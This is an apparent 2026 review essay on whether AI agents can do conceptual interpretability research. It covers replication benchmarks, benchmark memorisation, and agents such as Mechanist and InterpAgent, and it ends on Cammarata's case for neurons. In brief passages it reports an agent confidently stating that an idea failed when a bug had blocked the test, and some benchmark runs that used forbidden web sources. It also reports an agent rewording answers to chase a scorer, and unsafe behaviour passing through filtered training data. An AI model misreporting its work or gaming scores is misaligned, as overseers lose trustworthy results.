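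Agents do better on work that resembles interpretability research, which mostly consists of running code on models and measuring what happens. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The same agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models.

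An agent that succeeds 46% of the time can improve its odds by trying again. If four attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 91% of the time (1 − 0.54⁴). Real attempts by copies of one model are not fully independent, and a person or an automated check has to recognise the attempt that worked. Still, a 12-hour PaperBench run with o1 cost only about $400 in 2025. So execution is no longer scarce for experiments that take a few hours and have a checkable outcome. It remains unreliable for long projects and when wrong results can look right.

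### What a perfect score would leave open

The benchmarks differ in how much of the conceptual work people have already done for the agent.

| Benchmark | Question | Unit or method | Metric | Left to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | From the paper | From the paper | Rubric written with an author | Code, missing details, priorities |
| RE-Bench | From the designers | Open | Scoring function on most tasks | The solution |
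| FrontierCS 2 | From the paper | Open, within the paper's code | Performance against the authors' code | The deleted part |

No agent in the table chooses the question or the metric. Terminal-Bench-Science explicitly aims for this division of labour, with agents taking over demanding workflows so that scientists can spend more time on things like defining research questions.

If *Towards Monosemanticity* were added to PaperBench, an agent would get a perfect score by training a working sparse autoencoder, interpreting its features and matching the published measurements. It would use an autoencoder because Bricken and colleagues did, so the score would not show whether the agent could have invented the method. The same caution applies to the interpretability agent Mechanist's record of reproducing 16 papers.

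Suppose, for illustration, that inventive agents get a perfect score 90% of the time and uninventive ones 80% of the time. A perfect score then multiplies the odds that an agent is inventive by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If inventive agents pass a withheld-concept test 30% of the time and uninventive ones 1% of the time, a pass multiplies those odds by 30. A pass on the withheld-concept test would therefore be far better evidence of level 3 ability, although the test is much harder.

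PaperBench can even penalise level 3 work. An agent might read Lee and colleagues' paper, decide that their vectors were a poor choice of unit and use a better one. It would lose marks for not implementing the paper's method, not running its experiments and not matching its results. RE-Bench wouldn't penalise this, because any solution that raises the score counts. A similar task for interpretability could reveal level 3 ability, though people would still have supplied the metric.

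Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, sees a closer connection between replication and original research. Hughes argues that because papers leave out details, replicating them takes the same kind of hypothesis-driven exploration as open-ended work. Hughes trained a fairly small model, Faraday, on replication tasks, and it outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on tasks it hadn't trained on. This is a good argument about experimental skill, since an agent that has to work out a missing training setting must form a guess, test it and revise it. But the agent can check its guess against the published result, and a researcher looking for a new unit has no such result to check against.

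Hughes's work also shows some progress in automating the writing of grading standards. In 2025, Starace and colleagues found that leading models struggled to produce a reliable rubric from start to finish, even with a lot of help from prompts. A year later, Hughes generated rubrics automatically, and the judge that used them agreed with human assessments. Such a rubric only turns a paper's existing standard into a checklist, which falls short of level 4. METR came closer to testing level 4 when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Evaluating AI models differs from judging units of analysis, but the failure is a reason to doubt that level 4 ability comes automatically with good execution.

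### An agent explains six published circuits

PaperBench has only one mechanistic interpretability paper, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) builds a replication test entirely from such work. It uses six circuits that people had already found and explained. Two of the circuits complete sentences about a pair of people. In one example, Mary and John go to a shop, John hands over a drink, and the model has to name the recipient, "Mary". The other four circuits pick a year later than a given one, form acronyms, recall the colour of an object and track which box an object is in. Together, the six circuits contain 143 components, nearly all of them attention heads.

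A research agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 studied one component at a time, starting from 20 example prompts. It had three main tools. It could see which earlier words a head drew on and which next words the head's output favoured. It could also replace that output with the same head's output on a different text and measure how the model's prediction changed. In each round, the agent examined the latest results, wrote several hypotheses and designed experiments to distinguish between them. It decided when to stop, then wrote a short description of the component's role. Claude then grouped components that had the same role.

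One head in the Mary and John circuit favours the name of the person who will receive the drink. To test whether this depended on the idea of giving, the agent wrote new sentences about talking and listening. It also tried three people instead of two, and companies instead of people, and concluded that the head works only for human names. These are sensible experiments at level 1, and the grouping is a modest step towards level 2. People had chosen the tasks, found the circuits and decided that heads were the parts to explain.

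Haklay and colleagues compared this agent with a baseline in which the same model got a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its description in a single pass. They ran the component analysis three times per circuit. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in all, about 14 for each component it analysed. A second model, GPT-5, read each description and matched it to one of the published ones. The agent and the baseline did reasonably well, and about equally so, but neither consistently matched the human analyses.

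If a shortage of experiments had been holding the baseline back, the agent should have pulled ahead. It didn't, which fits the idea that execution is no longer the scarce input. But the result could also come from the test's design, since the judge saw only the final descriptions and gave no credit for better experiments. Matching is also easy in some circuits. The year circuit has just two published descriptions, one for all its heads and one for all its neuron layers, so a judge choosing at random would be right half the time.

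### When the agent disagrees with the paper

The published explanation can be wrong. One attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, was labeled a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the word or word-piece just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of them.

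This makes the published answer doubtful, though it doesn't prove that the agent's description was better. The label came from a study of the Mary and John task, and a head might attend to the previous token there and do other things elsewhere. Something similar happened with the circuit that tracks objects in boxes. Its discoverers had described a group of 40 heads as fetching the correct object, but when Haklay and colleagues tested all of them on 500 examples, several didn't behave that way.

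A replication score counts such disagreements as errors by the agent. If a published account is right about 90 of 100 components, an agent that is right about all 100 will score 90%, while an agent that has memorised the paper will score 100%. The judge in this test also had to choose one of the published descriptions, so it could not record that the agent had found a better one. As agents get closer to the human standard, which is when the score starts to matter most, more of the remaining disagreements will be human mistakes and the score will become less useful.

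### Agents that already know the answer

Memorisation is a real problem here. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2, without letting it run experiments or use the internet. Claude gave the layer and number of the three heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence, the four that suppress the wrong name, and many of the others. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

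This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task while analysing the circuit. Most of its descriptions avoided the original paper's vocabulary, although one from the one-shot system used the paper's term "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published account perfectly, even though both effectively had the answer already. So an imperfect score and original-sounding descriptions don't prove that an agent worked out the answer itself.

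Even if a model doesn't remember a published result, it may be able to guess it. Claude didn't recognise the boxes task by name, but from a single example sentence it guessed an algorithm much like the published one. Researchers have explained only a few kinds of circuit in detail, and their explanations have a lot in common, so a well-informed guess will often be close.

To find out how much Claude relied on evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results. They mixed each true result with a randomly shuffled version of itself:

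result shown = (1 − α) × true result + α × shuffled result

The systems received the real data at α = 0 and only noise at α = 1. A system reciting from memory should do equally well at every noise level. Performance on the Mary and John circuit changed little up to α = 0.7, then fell substantially. Haklay and colleagues conclude that memory alone can't explain the results. This seems right, but memory could still have helped a lot. The systems may have recovered the real pattern from noisy data, or they may have filled the gaps from memory until the data contradicted it too strongly.

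PaperBench has the same weakness. The original code for almost all its papers is online, so models may have seen it in training. Starace and colleagues thought in 2025 that the papers were too recent for this to matter much, but that it might matter for later models. A high score from a model trained in 2026 is therefore harder to interpret than the low scores of 2025. Blocking websites only partly helps, because a model can still recall code from training. In the original tests, 10 of the 646 runs used forbidden sources, and the researchers could catch those because the addresses appeared in the logs, but recall wouldn't appear there.

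### Swapping heads instead of checking the answer

Haklay and colleagues propose a different test, which needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging them should hardly change what the model does. The test uses the two separable parts of a head, one that determines which words it attends to (KQ) and one that determines what information it passes on from them (OV).

1. Take two heads in the circuit and swap their KQ parts, leaving everything else alone.
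2. Run the model on 40 examples of the task and measure how far its predicted probabilities for the next word have moved. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when the predictions are identical.
3. Undo the swap, do the same with the OV parts, and average the two distances. This is the distance between the heads.
4. Repeat for every pair. The 18 heads of the GPT-2 circuit make 153 pairs, so the test needs 306 swaps.
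5. Check whether each head is closer to the heads in its own group than to those in other groups.

The last step uses a standard statistic, the silhouette score. If a is a head's average distance from the rest of its group, and b its average distance from the nearest other group, then

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3 scores 0.67. If the distances were swapped, it would score −0.67, a sign that it was in the wrong group. The average score over all heads measures how good the grouping is.

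| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, average | Agent's groups, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups beat random ones on every circuit, so the measure seems to pick up something real. The agent's groups also beat random ones but on average scored below the published groups. In three of the five circuits, however, the agent's best run scored higher than the published grouping. A replication test could never give that result, because it treats the published grouping as perfect. The best run's score is partly luck, since scores varied a lot from run to run, but researchers could use the measure to choose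 among runs without knowing the answer.

Even the human groupings score low, out of a maximum of 1, possibly because heads in different layers do the same job on information in different formats, so swapping them breaks the model anyway. The measure covers only attention heads, and it can't score the year circuit because all of that circuit's heads belong to one published group. In the Pythia circuit, four of the seven published groups contain only one head, so there is nothing to swap it with.

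A larger gap is that the calculation ignores the wording of the descriptions. If an agent put all the name-copying heads in one group and described them as detecting full stops, it would get the same score as if it had described them correctly. The test checks only whether heads with the same description are alike, so researchers would need another test for whether the description is true. The test doesn't solve memorisation either, because an agent that recited the published groups for the GPT-2 circuit would score 0.21, well above the real agent's average.

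Most importantly for levels 3 and 4, the measure compares only whole attention heads. It can help researchers decide which descriptions of heads to believe, but not whether to divide the network into heads. If a mechanism uses parts of three heads, as the parameter components of Bushnaq and colleagues suggest some do, swapping whole heads will still produce a distance for every pair and a score for every grouping. The best score will not show that the layer should have been divided differently.

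## What interpretability agents have proposed so far

Agents have been explaining parts of neural networks since 2023, and some can now run a whole study. Almost everything they have proposed belongs to levels 1 and 2 of the scale. The closest they have come to a new unit is a variant of the sparse autoencoder, which Claude built in early 2026 from a method published in 2010.

### Describing a given component

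Early agents studied one component at a time. *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) describes FIND, a benchmark that MIT researchers built from artificial functions, including imitation neurons that respond to a single concept. The agent can't look inside a function, so it feeds in words and reads the responses. If "car" gets a higher response than "tree" or "happiness", the agent might try planes and boats next, and conclude that the neuron responds to road transport. The researchers know the right answer (here, ground transport) because they wrote the functions, whereas nobody knows it for certain in a real network. The agents did better than earlier automated methods but failed to describe almost half the functions accurately, probably because they tried too few inputs where a function behaved irregularly.

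Several of the same researchers published MAIA in 2024. It does similar work on vision models, generating and editing images to find out what a neuron responds to (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026, *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*).

Later agents had better models and more tools, but it is hard to show that they beat a single prompt. When Haklay and colleagues gave their agent ready-made circuits to describe, it did about as well as a one-pass baseline. Parkhamchuk and Payne got a similar result in *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, using 27 SAE features from a small Gemma model. Their baseline was Delphi, a software library that shows a language model texts that activate a feature and asks for a description. Their agent could also write test sentences, look at weaker activations and amplify the feature to see how the output changed.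 A language model then scored each description, mainly by using it to predict which texts and words activate the feature. Delphi averaged 83.8% and the agent 81.6%. Human interpretability researchers, who also had tools for testing prompts and amplifying features, averaged 67.6%.

The human descriptions were probably not the worst. One researcher's description, that a feature fires on "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59% at predicting the right texts. Delphi's description, just "so far", scored 97.5%. Weaker activations are messier than strong ones, and a description that covers them is harder for a model to apply. The agent shifted towards descriptions like Delphi's because those scored well. On one feature, it tested four theories and then reworded its answer 45 times for a 2% gain.

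Parkhamchuk and Payne see weak evidence in these results that the features are the limit, since many have no clean meaning that fits in a sentence. If so, agents working at level 1 have already run into a level 3 problem that they can't fix by rewriting descriptions. Scoring is also a problem, because about 15% of the features they examined are better explained by their effect on the network's output, but the scoring doesn't reward explanations that mention this effect. The agent also rarely used the tools that would have revealed it. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents an agent designed to interpret features using both the network's input and its output.

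### Refining explanations and discovering features

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system, InterpAgent, has two loops, the first of which refines explanations. The agent starts with one or more descriptions of a feature, writes 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and runs them through the network. It scores the descriptions on seven measures, looks at where the leading ones fail, and writes new versions. If two quite different descriptions do equally well, it reports the feature as polysemantic and keeps both.

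After up to four rounds of refinement, a refined description ranked above the original for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These win rates don't show that refinement helps, because the original was ranked against four refined versions. If all five were equally good and ranked at random, a refined one would come first 80% of the time. Two of the three results are close to that figure, and the third is well below it.

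The individual cases are more convincing. One feature was originally described as being about technology and troubleshooting. All four refined descriptions included its response to informal French, which the original had missed.

The second loop, feature discovery, addresses a different problem. Someone who wants to know how a network handles Spanish has thousands of features to choose from and no idea where to look. The loop works as follows:

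1. Run a set of prompts with group labels, such as Spanish and other languages, through the network and record how active every feature is on each prompt.
2. Connect prompts with similar activations and look for clusters, to see whether the groups are visible inside the network.
3. For each feature, use a rank test to check whether it tends to be more active on one group than on the rest.
4. Correct for the number of tests, discard small differences and rank what remains. Without the correction, a 5% threshold applied to 16,000 meaningless features would pass about 800 of them.
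5. Have a language model screen the candidates. It keeps between 0.2% and 4%.

A "discovered feature" is therefore a feature from an already trained dictionary that is reliably more active on one group of prompts and survives the screening. The agent's task is to match these existing features to topics. This still requires prompts with group labels, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando leave fully unsupervised discovery to future work.

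They also ran the procedure on the neurons, instead of SAE features, of a network whose weights are mostly zero, and it recovered neurons that researchers had already identified by hand. The procedure can evidently work with different units, but a person has to choose which ones to give it.

### Choosing one feature out of 131,072

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of search into a benchmark. It reverses the usual level 1 task by giving the agent a description and asking it to find the component. For each of 20 concepts, including Portuguese, cats, tax filing and clinical symptoms, the agent has to pick the best of 131,072 features in a fixed SAE dictionary for the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT. It writes up to 64 texts per request and gets back either the most active features or measurements of features it asks about. It can make unlimited requests before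 submitting one feature number.

Tan and colleagues then use three scores to compare that feature with one that experts had chosen, on texts the agent hasn't seen. Some of the texts express the concept, and the rest are controls, including near misses such as an English text about Portuguese.

**Rank** = 100 × 2r_expert / (r_agent + r_expert)

Here r is a feature's average rank among all 131,072 features by activation on texts that express the concept. A feature scores 100 if it is as prominent as the experts' feature, and up to 200 if it is more prominent.

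**Selectivity** = 100 × max(0, 2A − 1)

A is the probability that a text expressing the concept activates the feature more than a control does, with ties counting as half. The rank test in InterpAgent's discovery loop uses the same statistic, up to scaling. At chance, A is 0.5 and the score is zero.

**Steering** = 100 × max(0, T_feature − max(T_none, T_random)) / 4

Tan and colleagues steer the model by adding the feature's direction to its activations while it generates text. T is a language model's rating, from 0 to 4, of how strongly that text expresses the concept. T has to be higher with the feature than with either the unmodified model or a random direction of the same size.

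The overall score is the average of the three. Ten agents attempted every task three times.

| | Experts' features | Best agent | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 85.56 | 65.82 | Kimi K3 |
| Rank | 100 | 75.35 | Claude Opus 5 |
| Selectivity | 98.92 | 92.91 | Kimi K3 |
| Steering | 57.75 | 31.47 | Grok 4.6 |

The agents were close to the experts on selectivity. On steering, the best agent's features raised the rating by about 1.3 points out of 4, compared with 2.3 for the experts' features. The comparison isn't quite fair, although Tan and colleagues treat the difference as a major gap in ability. The agents' tool reported only activations, so they couldn't test steering before submitting, and some of the experts' features came from public presets made for steering. An agent could hardly be expected to match those unless it got lucky or strong activation happened to go with strong steering.

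The agents' mistakes in reading their own measurements are more worrying. Claude Opus 5 was looking for a Portuguese feature and sensibly tested the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English. But the feature it submitted activated more strongly on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). Its submission scored 13.9 overall, while Kimi K3 found the experts' own feature and scored 95.0. GLM-5.2 was looking for a clinical symptoms feature and chose one with an activation of 70.25 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, which it dismissed as negligible in its report. The feature was probably responding to the format of clinical documents.

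The same models can also test their candidates carefully. While searching for a cat feature, Opus 5 found a candidate that activated at 32.92 on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer", which gave 44.00, and "Catalytic converter", which gave 24.54. It concluded that the candidate detected the letters "cat", rejected it and later found the experts' feature.

A feature can also be selective without being important. GPT-5.6 Sol found one for Portuguese that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the experts' choice, but its Rank score was only 3.97. The formula implies that its average position was about 49 times further down the list than the experts' feature's. The network may have several directions associated with Portuguese, and it isn't obvious that the most active one should be called the Portuguese feature. People settled that question when they wrote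 the benchmark's formulas.

No agent could have made a level 3 proposal here, however good it was, because the only possible answer is the number of a feature in the dictionary. An agent that noticed that the network spreads a concept over three features, or that the dictionary has no good feature for it, would still have to submit one number. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that such cases may exist. It reports that some of the units that affect a model's behaviour are products of two vectors, one for a thing and one for the role it plays, such as "dog" and "subject of the sentence". If a concept is represented this way, every answer in the dictionary is at best partly right, but the benchmark will still rank the agents.

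### Mechanist and its map of the literature

The most ambitious of these systems comes from Zhejiang University and its collaborators. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, describe a system that turns a one-line request into a finished study, using four agents that all run on Claude Opus 4.7:

- The hypothesis agent searches the literature and proposes a behaviour, a mechanism behind it or a use for the mechanism.
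- The experiment agent chooses the data, models, methods and measures, then writes and runs the code.
- The verification agent checks that the reported numbers come from real runs, and that the conclusion holds with other methods, data or models.
- The iteration agent combines this feedback with a review by GPT-5.4, and sends the work back to the hypothesis or experiment agent if necessary.

Two resources support them. One is a graph of about 13,000 studies of how AI models work, linked to a database of 43 million papers from 26 fields. The other is a library of 32 methods, each with code, instructions and notes on how it tends to fail. The methods include SAEs, transcoders, ablation and automated circuit discovery.

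How studies are sorted affects the kind of idea the system produces. The graph has three axes: the part of the model, the situation and the method of analysis. People designed the categories, and another language model sorted the papers into them. Wang and colleagues say that the system can find combinations that few people have studied and treat them as possible research directions. This works well for generating level 2 ideas. But a new kind of unit would need a new entry on the first axis, and combining existing entries won't supply one. That entry would have to come from the other fields or from the model itself.

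The graph seems to help. In one test, Mechanist generated 140 hypotheses with it and 140 without it. The hypotheses generated without it were more alike, and their variety stopped growing sooner. So the published work of human researchers added some variety that the model's own knowledge did not supply.

Wang and colleagues compared Mechanist with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and AI Scientist, an earlier research system. In the test of hypotheses, all three ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and got the same broad requests, such as improving the safety of language models through mechanistic interpretability. GPT-5.6 Sol rated Mechanist's hypotheses highest for novelty, impact and testability. These ratings are weak evidence, since model judges tend to overrate the novelty of research questions that models write.

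The test of experiments is stronger. Each system received the main claim of each of 16 recent papers, without the paper or its code, and had to design experiments to check it. Three human experts graded the work on data, design, execution and analysis. Mechanist scored between 83.3% and 92.2% on the four criteria, about 9 to 13 points above Claude Code and 31 to 38 above AI Scientist. Some of its lead came from specialist knowledge. For example, Mechanist used separate data to choose the strength of its interventions, while Claude Code used a fixed value.

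People still decide what Mechanist works on and what counts as success. Wang and colleagues say it can run on its own, but they recommend leaving both decisions to human users as a safeguard. They also say they will release the requests users typed for each study, which will help show how much of each idea was already in the request.

### Belief heads

Mechanist's most interesting result concerns what a language model does when someone in the text is wrong. Suppose a model has learned that the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey, and is given a text in which James believes it is in Los Angeles. It should answer "Los Angeles" when asked what James thinks and "New Jersey" when asked about reality. Earlier research had shown that models often confuse the two. Wang and colleagues call the first kind of question attributed belief and the second personal belief.

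Mechanist built 227 pairs of true and false statements and looked for the attention heads responsible, mainly in a small model called Pythia-1B. It ranked heads using the Fisher score of each parameter θ:

F(θ) = average over questions of (∂s/∂θ)²

A parameter gets a high score if changing it slightly would greatly change the log-probability of the correct answer. Mechanist combined the scores within each head, took the heads that ranked highest on belief questions and excluded those that mattered a lot for plain factual recall. Then it set the output of the remaining heads to zero and tested the model again.

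| Pythia-1B | Accuracy on what James thinks | Accuracy on reality | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.86 | 0.78 | 7.96 |
| One head in layer 4 zeroed | 0.34 | 0.71 | 8.05 |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 zeroed | 1.00 | 0.21 | 8.23 |

Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues give the first accuracy as 0.83. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text, so the small increases mean that it still worked normally otherwise. Zeroing random heads changed little. The test has two possible answers, so guessing would give 0.50. A score of 0.34 means that, without the layer 4 head, the model usually gave the true fact when asked what James thinks. Without the other three heads, it nearly always repeated James's mistake, even when asked about reality.

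Mechanist called these components belief heads. It found similar ones in other model families, and found that the ability to report James's belief appears early in training, while the ability to set it aside develops later. It then amplified whichever heads suited each question. This improved accuracy on new questions by 15.3 points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B. Adding a hint to the prompt helped less in all three. Oddly, the largest gain was in Pythia-410M, the only one of the three in which Mechanist had found no clean set of belief heads.

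The name may be too strong. The words "the final is held in" appear twice in the prompt, followed by "Los Angeles" in the statement of what James believes and by a blank in the statement of what he thinks. An induction head, a type known since 2021, finds an earlier occurrence of the same words and copies what came next, so it would answer "Los Angeles" without representing anyone's belief. There is some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, in which the layer 4 head copies regardless of the question. If that were true, zeroing the head should have improved the answers about reality, but they got slightly worse. A control with no believer, such as a road sign with the wrong city on it, would help test the explanation.

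Even if the name is right, the result belongs at level 2. People had studied attention heads for years, and the ranking and zeroing are standard methods. The distinction between what is true and what someone believes comes from research on people, where psychologists call it theory of mind. Wang and colleagues call it "our distinction" in one place and say Mechanist defined it in another, so it isn't clear who brought it into the study. If nobody had found these heads before, the new contribution is the claim that particular examples of a known type of component do a particular job.

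There is a respectable case for rating this account above Level 2. A label describes when a component is active, whereas this account covers two opposed groups of heads, predicts what happens when either is missing, explains the order in which two abilities develop and leads to a working intervention. Wang and colleagues also link the two kinds of mistake to two known human biases, in which another person's belief distorts our own judgement or our own knowledge distorts our view of the other person. Someone might argue that "belief head" is a new kind of unit, defined by its function, which future researchers could look for in any model. But the same is true of induction heads, which were a human discovery and among the most useful in the field. That discovery also relied on the assumption that the network divides into heads, so it too would be Level 2, which can include very good science.

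The results from larger models make that assumption look more doubtful. Three heads were enough to account for the answers about reality in Pythia-1B, but Mechanist needed the top 25 heads in Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B. Larger models may spread the computation over many heads, or the computation may belong to some other unit that cuts across heads, as many of the parameter components of Bushnaq and colleagues do. A researcher who suspected the second explanation might have tried another decomposition, but Mechanist kept the head as its unit and described the mechanism as increasingly distributed.

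Mechanist's other studies are further from proposing a new unit. In one, it trained a model to give unsafe laboratory advice, had that model write training data, and kept only the advice that a filter judged safe. A second model trained on this apparently safe data gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of questions with images, up from 20.3% before the training. This is a worrying finding about behaviour that required no claim about the model's parts. In another study, Mechanist searched the existing labels of an SAE for a DNA model, found a feature for a common protein shape called the alpha helix, and amplified it. The predicted share of helix in the resulting proteins rose from 43.8% to 56.6%.

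### A new encoder from an old paper

The lack of level 3 proposals from these systems is weak evidence about what the underlying models can do, because the systems' designers mostly asked for something else. The functions in FIND, the dictionary in *SAEScientist-Bench* and the features in InterpAgent were fixed in advance, and Mechanist's requests concerned behaviour and mechanisms. A better test is to ask an agent to improve the decomposition itself.

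*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how its author gave Claude Opus 4.6 a benchmark of artificial activations, told it to improve SAEs, and left it running overnight. The benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, mixes about 16,000 known directions, so researchers can check whether an SAE finds the right ones. The best existing design had an F1 score of 0.88. (F1 is high when a feature fires on most of the inputs that contain its concept and few of the others.) By morning, Claude's design had reached 0.95. A day later, with occasional hints, Claude had raised the score to 0.97, which matched a classifier given the correct answers.

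The idea that most surprised the researcher came from a 2010 paper on sparse coding. An ordinary SAE computes the strength of every feature in one step and keeps the strongest few. Claude's version then reconstructs the activations from those features, subtracts the result from the original activations, and computes feature strengths again from the remainder. It adds 0.3 times these new strengths to the first ones and again keeps the strongest few.

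To see why this can help, suppose the activations contain concept P at strength 1 and concept Q at strength 0.5. A third concept, R, is absent, but its direction partly overlaps with P's (cosine 0.6). The SAE may keep two features.

| Concept | True strength | First reading | Reading of what is left over | Corrected reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1.00 | −0.36 | 0.89 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
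| R | 0 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.42 |

On the first reading, the SAE wrongly keeps P and R. The reconstruction contains some of R that was never in the activations and none of Q, so the leftover is evidence against R and for Q. After the correction, the SAE keeps P and Q.

The post lists where each of the improvements came from, which is the sort of record that any claim about an agent's concept needs.

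| Change to the SAE | Origin |
|---|---|
| Second look at the leftover | Claude, from the 2010 paper |
| Extra weight on badly reconstructed examples | Claude, from a paper on SAEs for rare concepts |
| Start with more active features and reduce the number | An option in the researcher's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
| Train smaller dictionaries inside a larger one more independently | An option in the code, with a hint from the researcher |
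| Reorder features by how often they fire | The researcher |

Claude also made mistakes that a supervisor had to catch. In one experiment, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea had failed. It also kept building on its first successes until the researcher pushed it to try something different.

The gains may not carry over from the benchmark to real language models. There, the second look seems to break the SAE at its original setting of 0.3, and at smaller settings the researcher couldn't tell its effect from noise. Properly evaluating one change can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing. The researcher suspects that Claude partly fitted its design to this one artificial model. A commenter also pointed out that interpretability researchers had already tried similar classical algorithms in 2024, so the idea is less new than it seemed.

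This falls short of level 3, even though Claude, like the human inventors of SAEs, adapted an old method from the sparse coding literature to neural networks. The inventors changed what researchers thought networks were made of, from neurons to directions, whereas Claude kept the directions and changed how the SAE determines which of them are present. The second look would be a better tool for finding a known kind of unit if it worked on real models. The benchmark couldn't have rewarded a more radical change, because its activations are sums of directions by construction.

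Another researcher, Bussmann, replied that a team of Claude agents had found a different solution to the same task two weeks earlier and reached 0.989. After the SAE selects its features, this method checks whether removing each one would make the reconstruction worse, and drops about a third of them. Bussmann had not tested it on real language models either. Both methods revise the SAE's initial estimate. This similarity could reflect a weakness of existing SAEs on this benchmark or a tendency of Claude's.

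*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes another kind of near miss. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best, to improve a simple probe. AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap in test error between that probe and the best possible one. The final design had complicated internal gates that a person might not have thought of. But people had already chosen the property the probe detects, and a probe doesn't divide the network into parts. One of the researchers later commented on the Claude post that a large early improvement in AlphaEvolve's run had come from "climbing randomness", and suspected that many reported gains from automated research are noise, because agents can try far more ideas than people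 can.

One of these SAE variants appeared in a blog post and the other in a comment on that post, so other candidates, including better ones, could easily have gone unnoticed.

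## Where the units proposed in 2026 came from

While agents were improving sparse autoencoders, people were still proposing bigger changes to the units. In July, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models keep a small set of internal concepts they can talk about and reason with. They called this set J-space. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on the neuron for bad reasons.

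### A return to the neuron

Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* (2020) with Olah and others. The paper did much to turn the field against neurons, and he now rejects its best-known examples. One was a neuron that fires for both cats and cars. *Zoom In* concluded that it detects several unrelated things. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. If he is right, the neuron should also fire for an open book or a bird in flight, which the older explanation doesn't predict.

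The other example was the car signal that spreads into a layer of dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah found this circuit in 2019 and thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He also says he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published one. An agent could have searched the literature and found no second example, but it couldn't have known that the discoverers had no unpublished ones either.

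Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training, as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but each step of its growth makes sense. The idea first appeared in a little-noticed part of a 2021 paper that Cammarata co-wrote, before he had watched neurons develop over training.

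The two theories make different predictions about small networks. If superposition is common, a network with fewer neurons should pack more unrelated concepts into each one. Cammarata trained versions of the image classifier InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts instead. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds. He also blames the original network's messy last layer on its architecture. In a version with the same size and training data but a few ordinary improvements, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easily interpretable, compared with almost none in the original.

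This is good evidence about InceptionV1, although "easily interpretable" is a loose standard. It is compatible with the pentagon example, in which five concepts shared two neurons. Those concepts occurred independently, so the network had no broader concept to merge them into. The example shows that superposition can happen, while Cammarata claims that real networks mostly do something else.

Neurons in language models can have positive or negative activations, and each sign, or "pole", may have its own function. His rough estimate, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, is that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, though it studied a different model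 with weaker tools.

He warns against taking the 90% too seriously. He included it because early reviewers felt lost without a number, but it depends on how many weak activations count and on what "one thing" means. For example, one neuron detects the Titanic, and its weaker activations extend to other voyages and to steam engines. A tool's output also listed several unrelated jobs for this neuron, but the tool used only the preceding words, and in many of those texts the next word was "boat".

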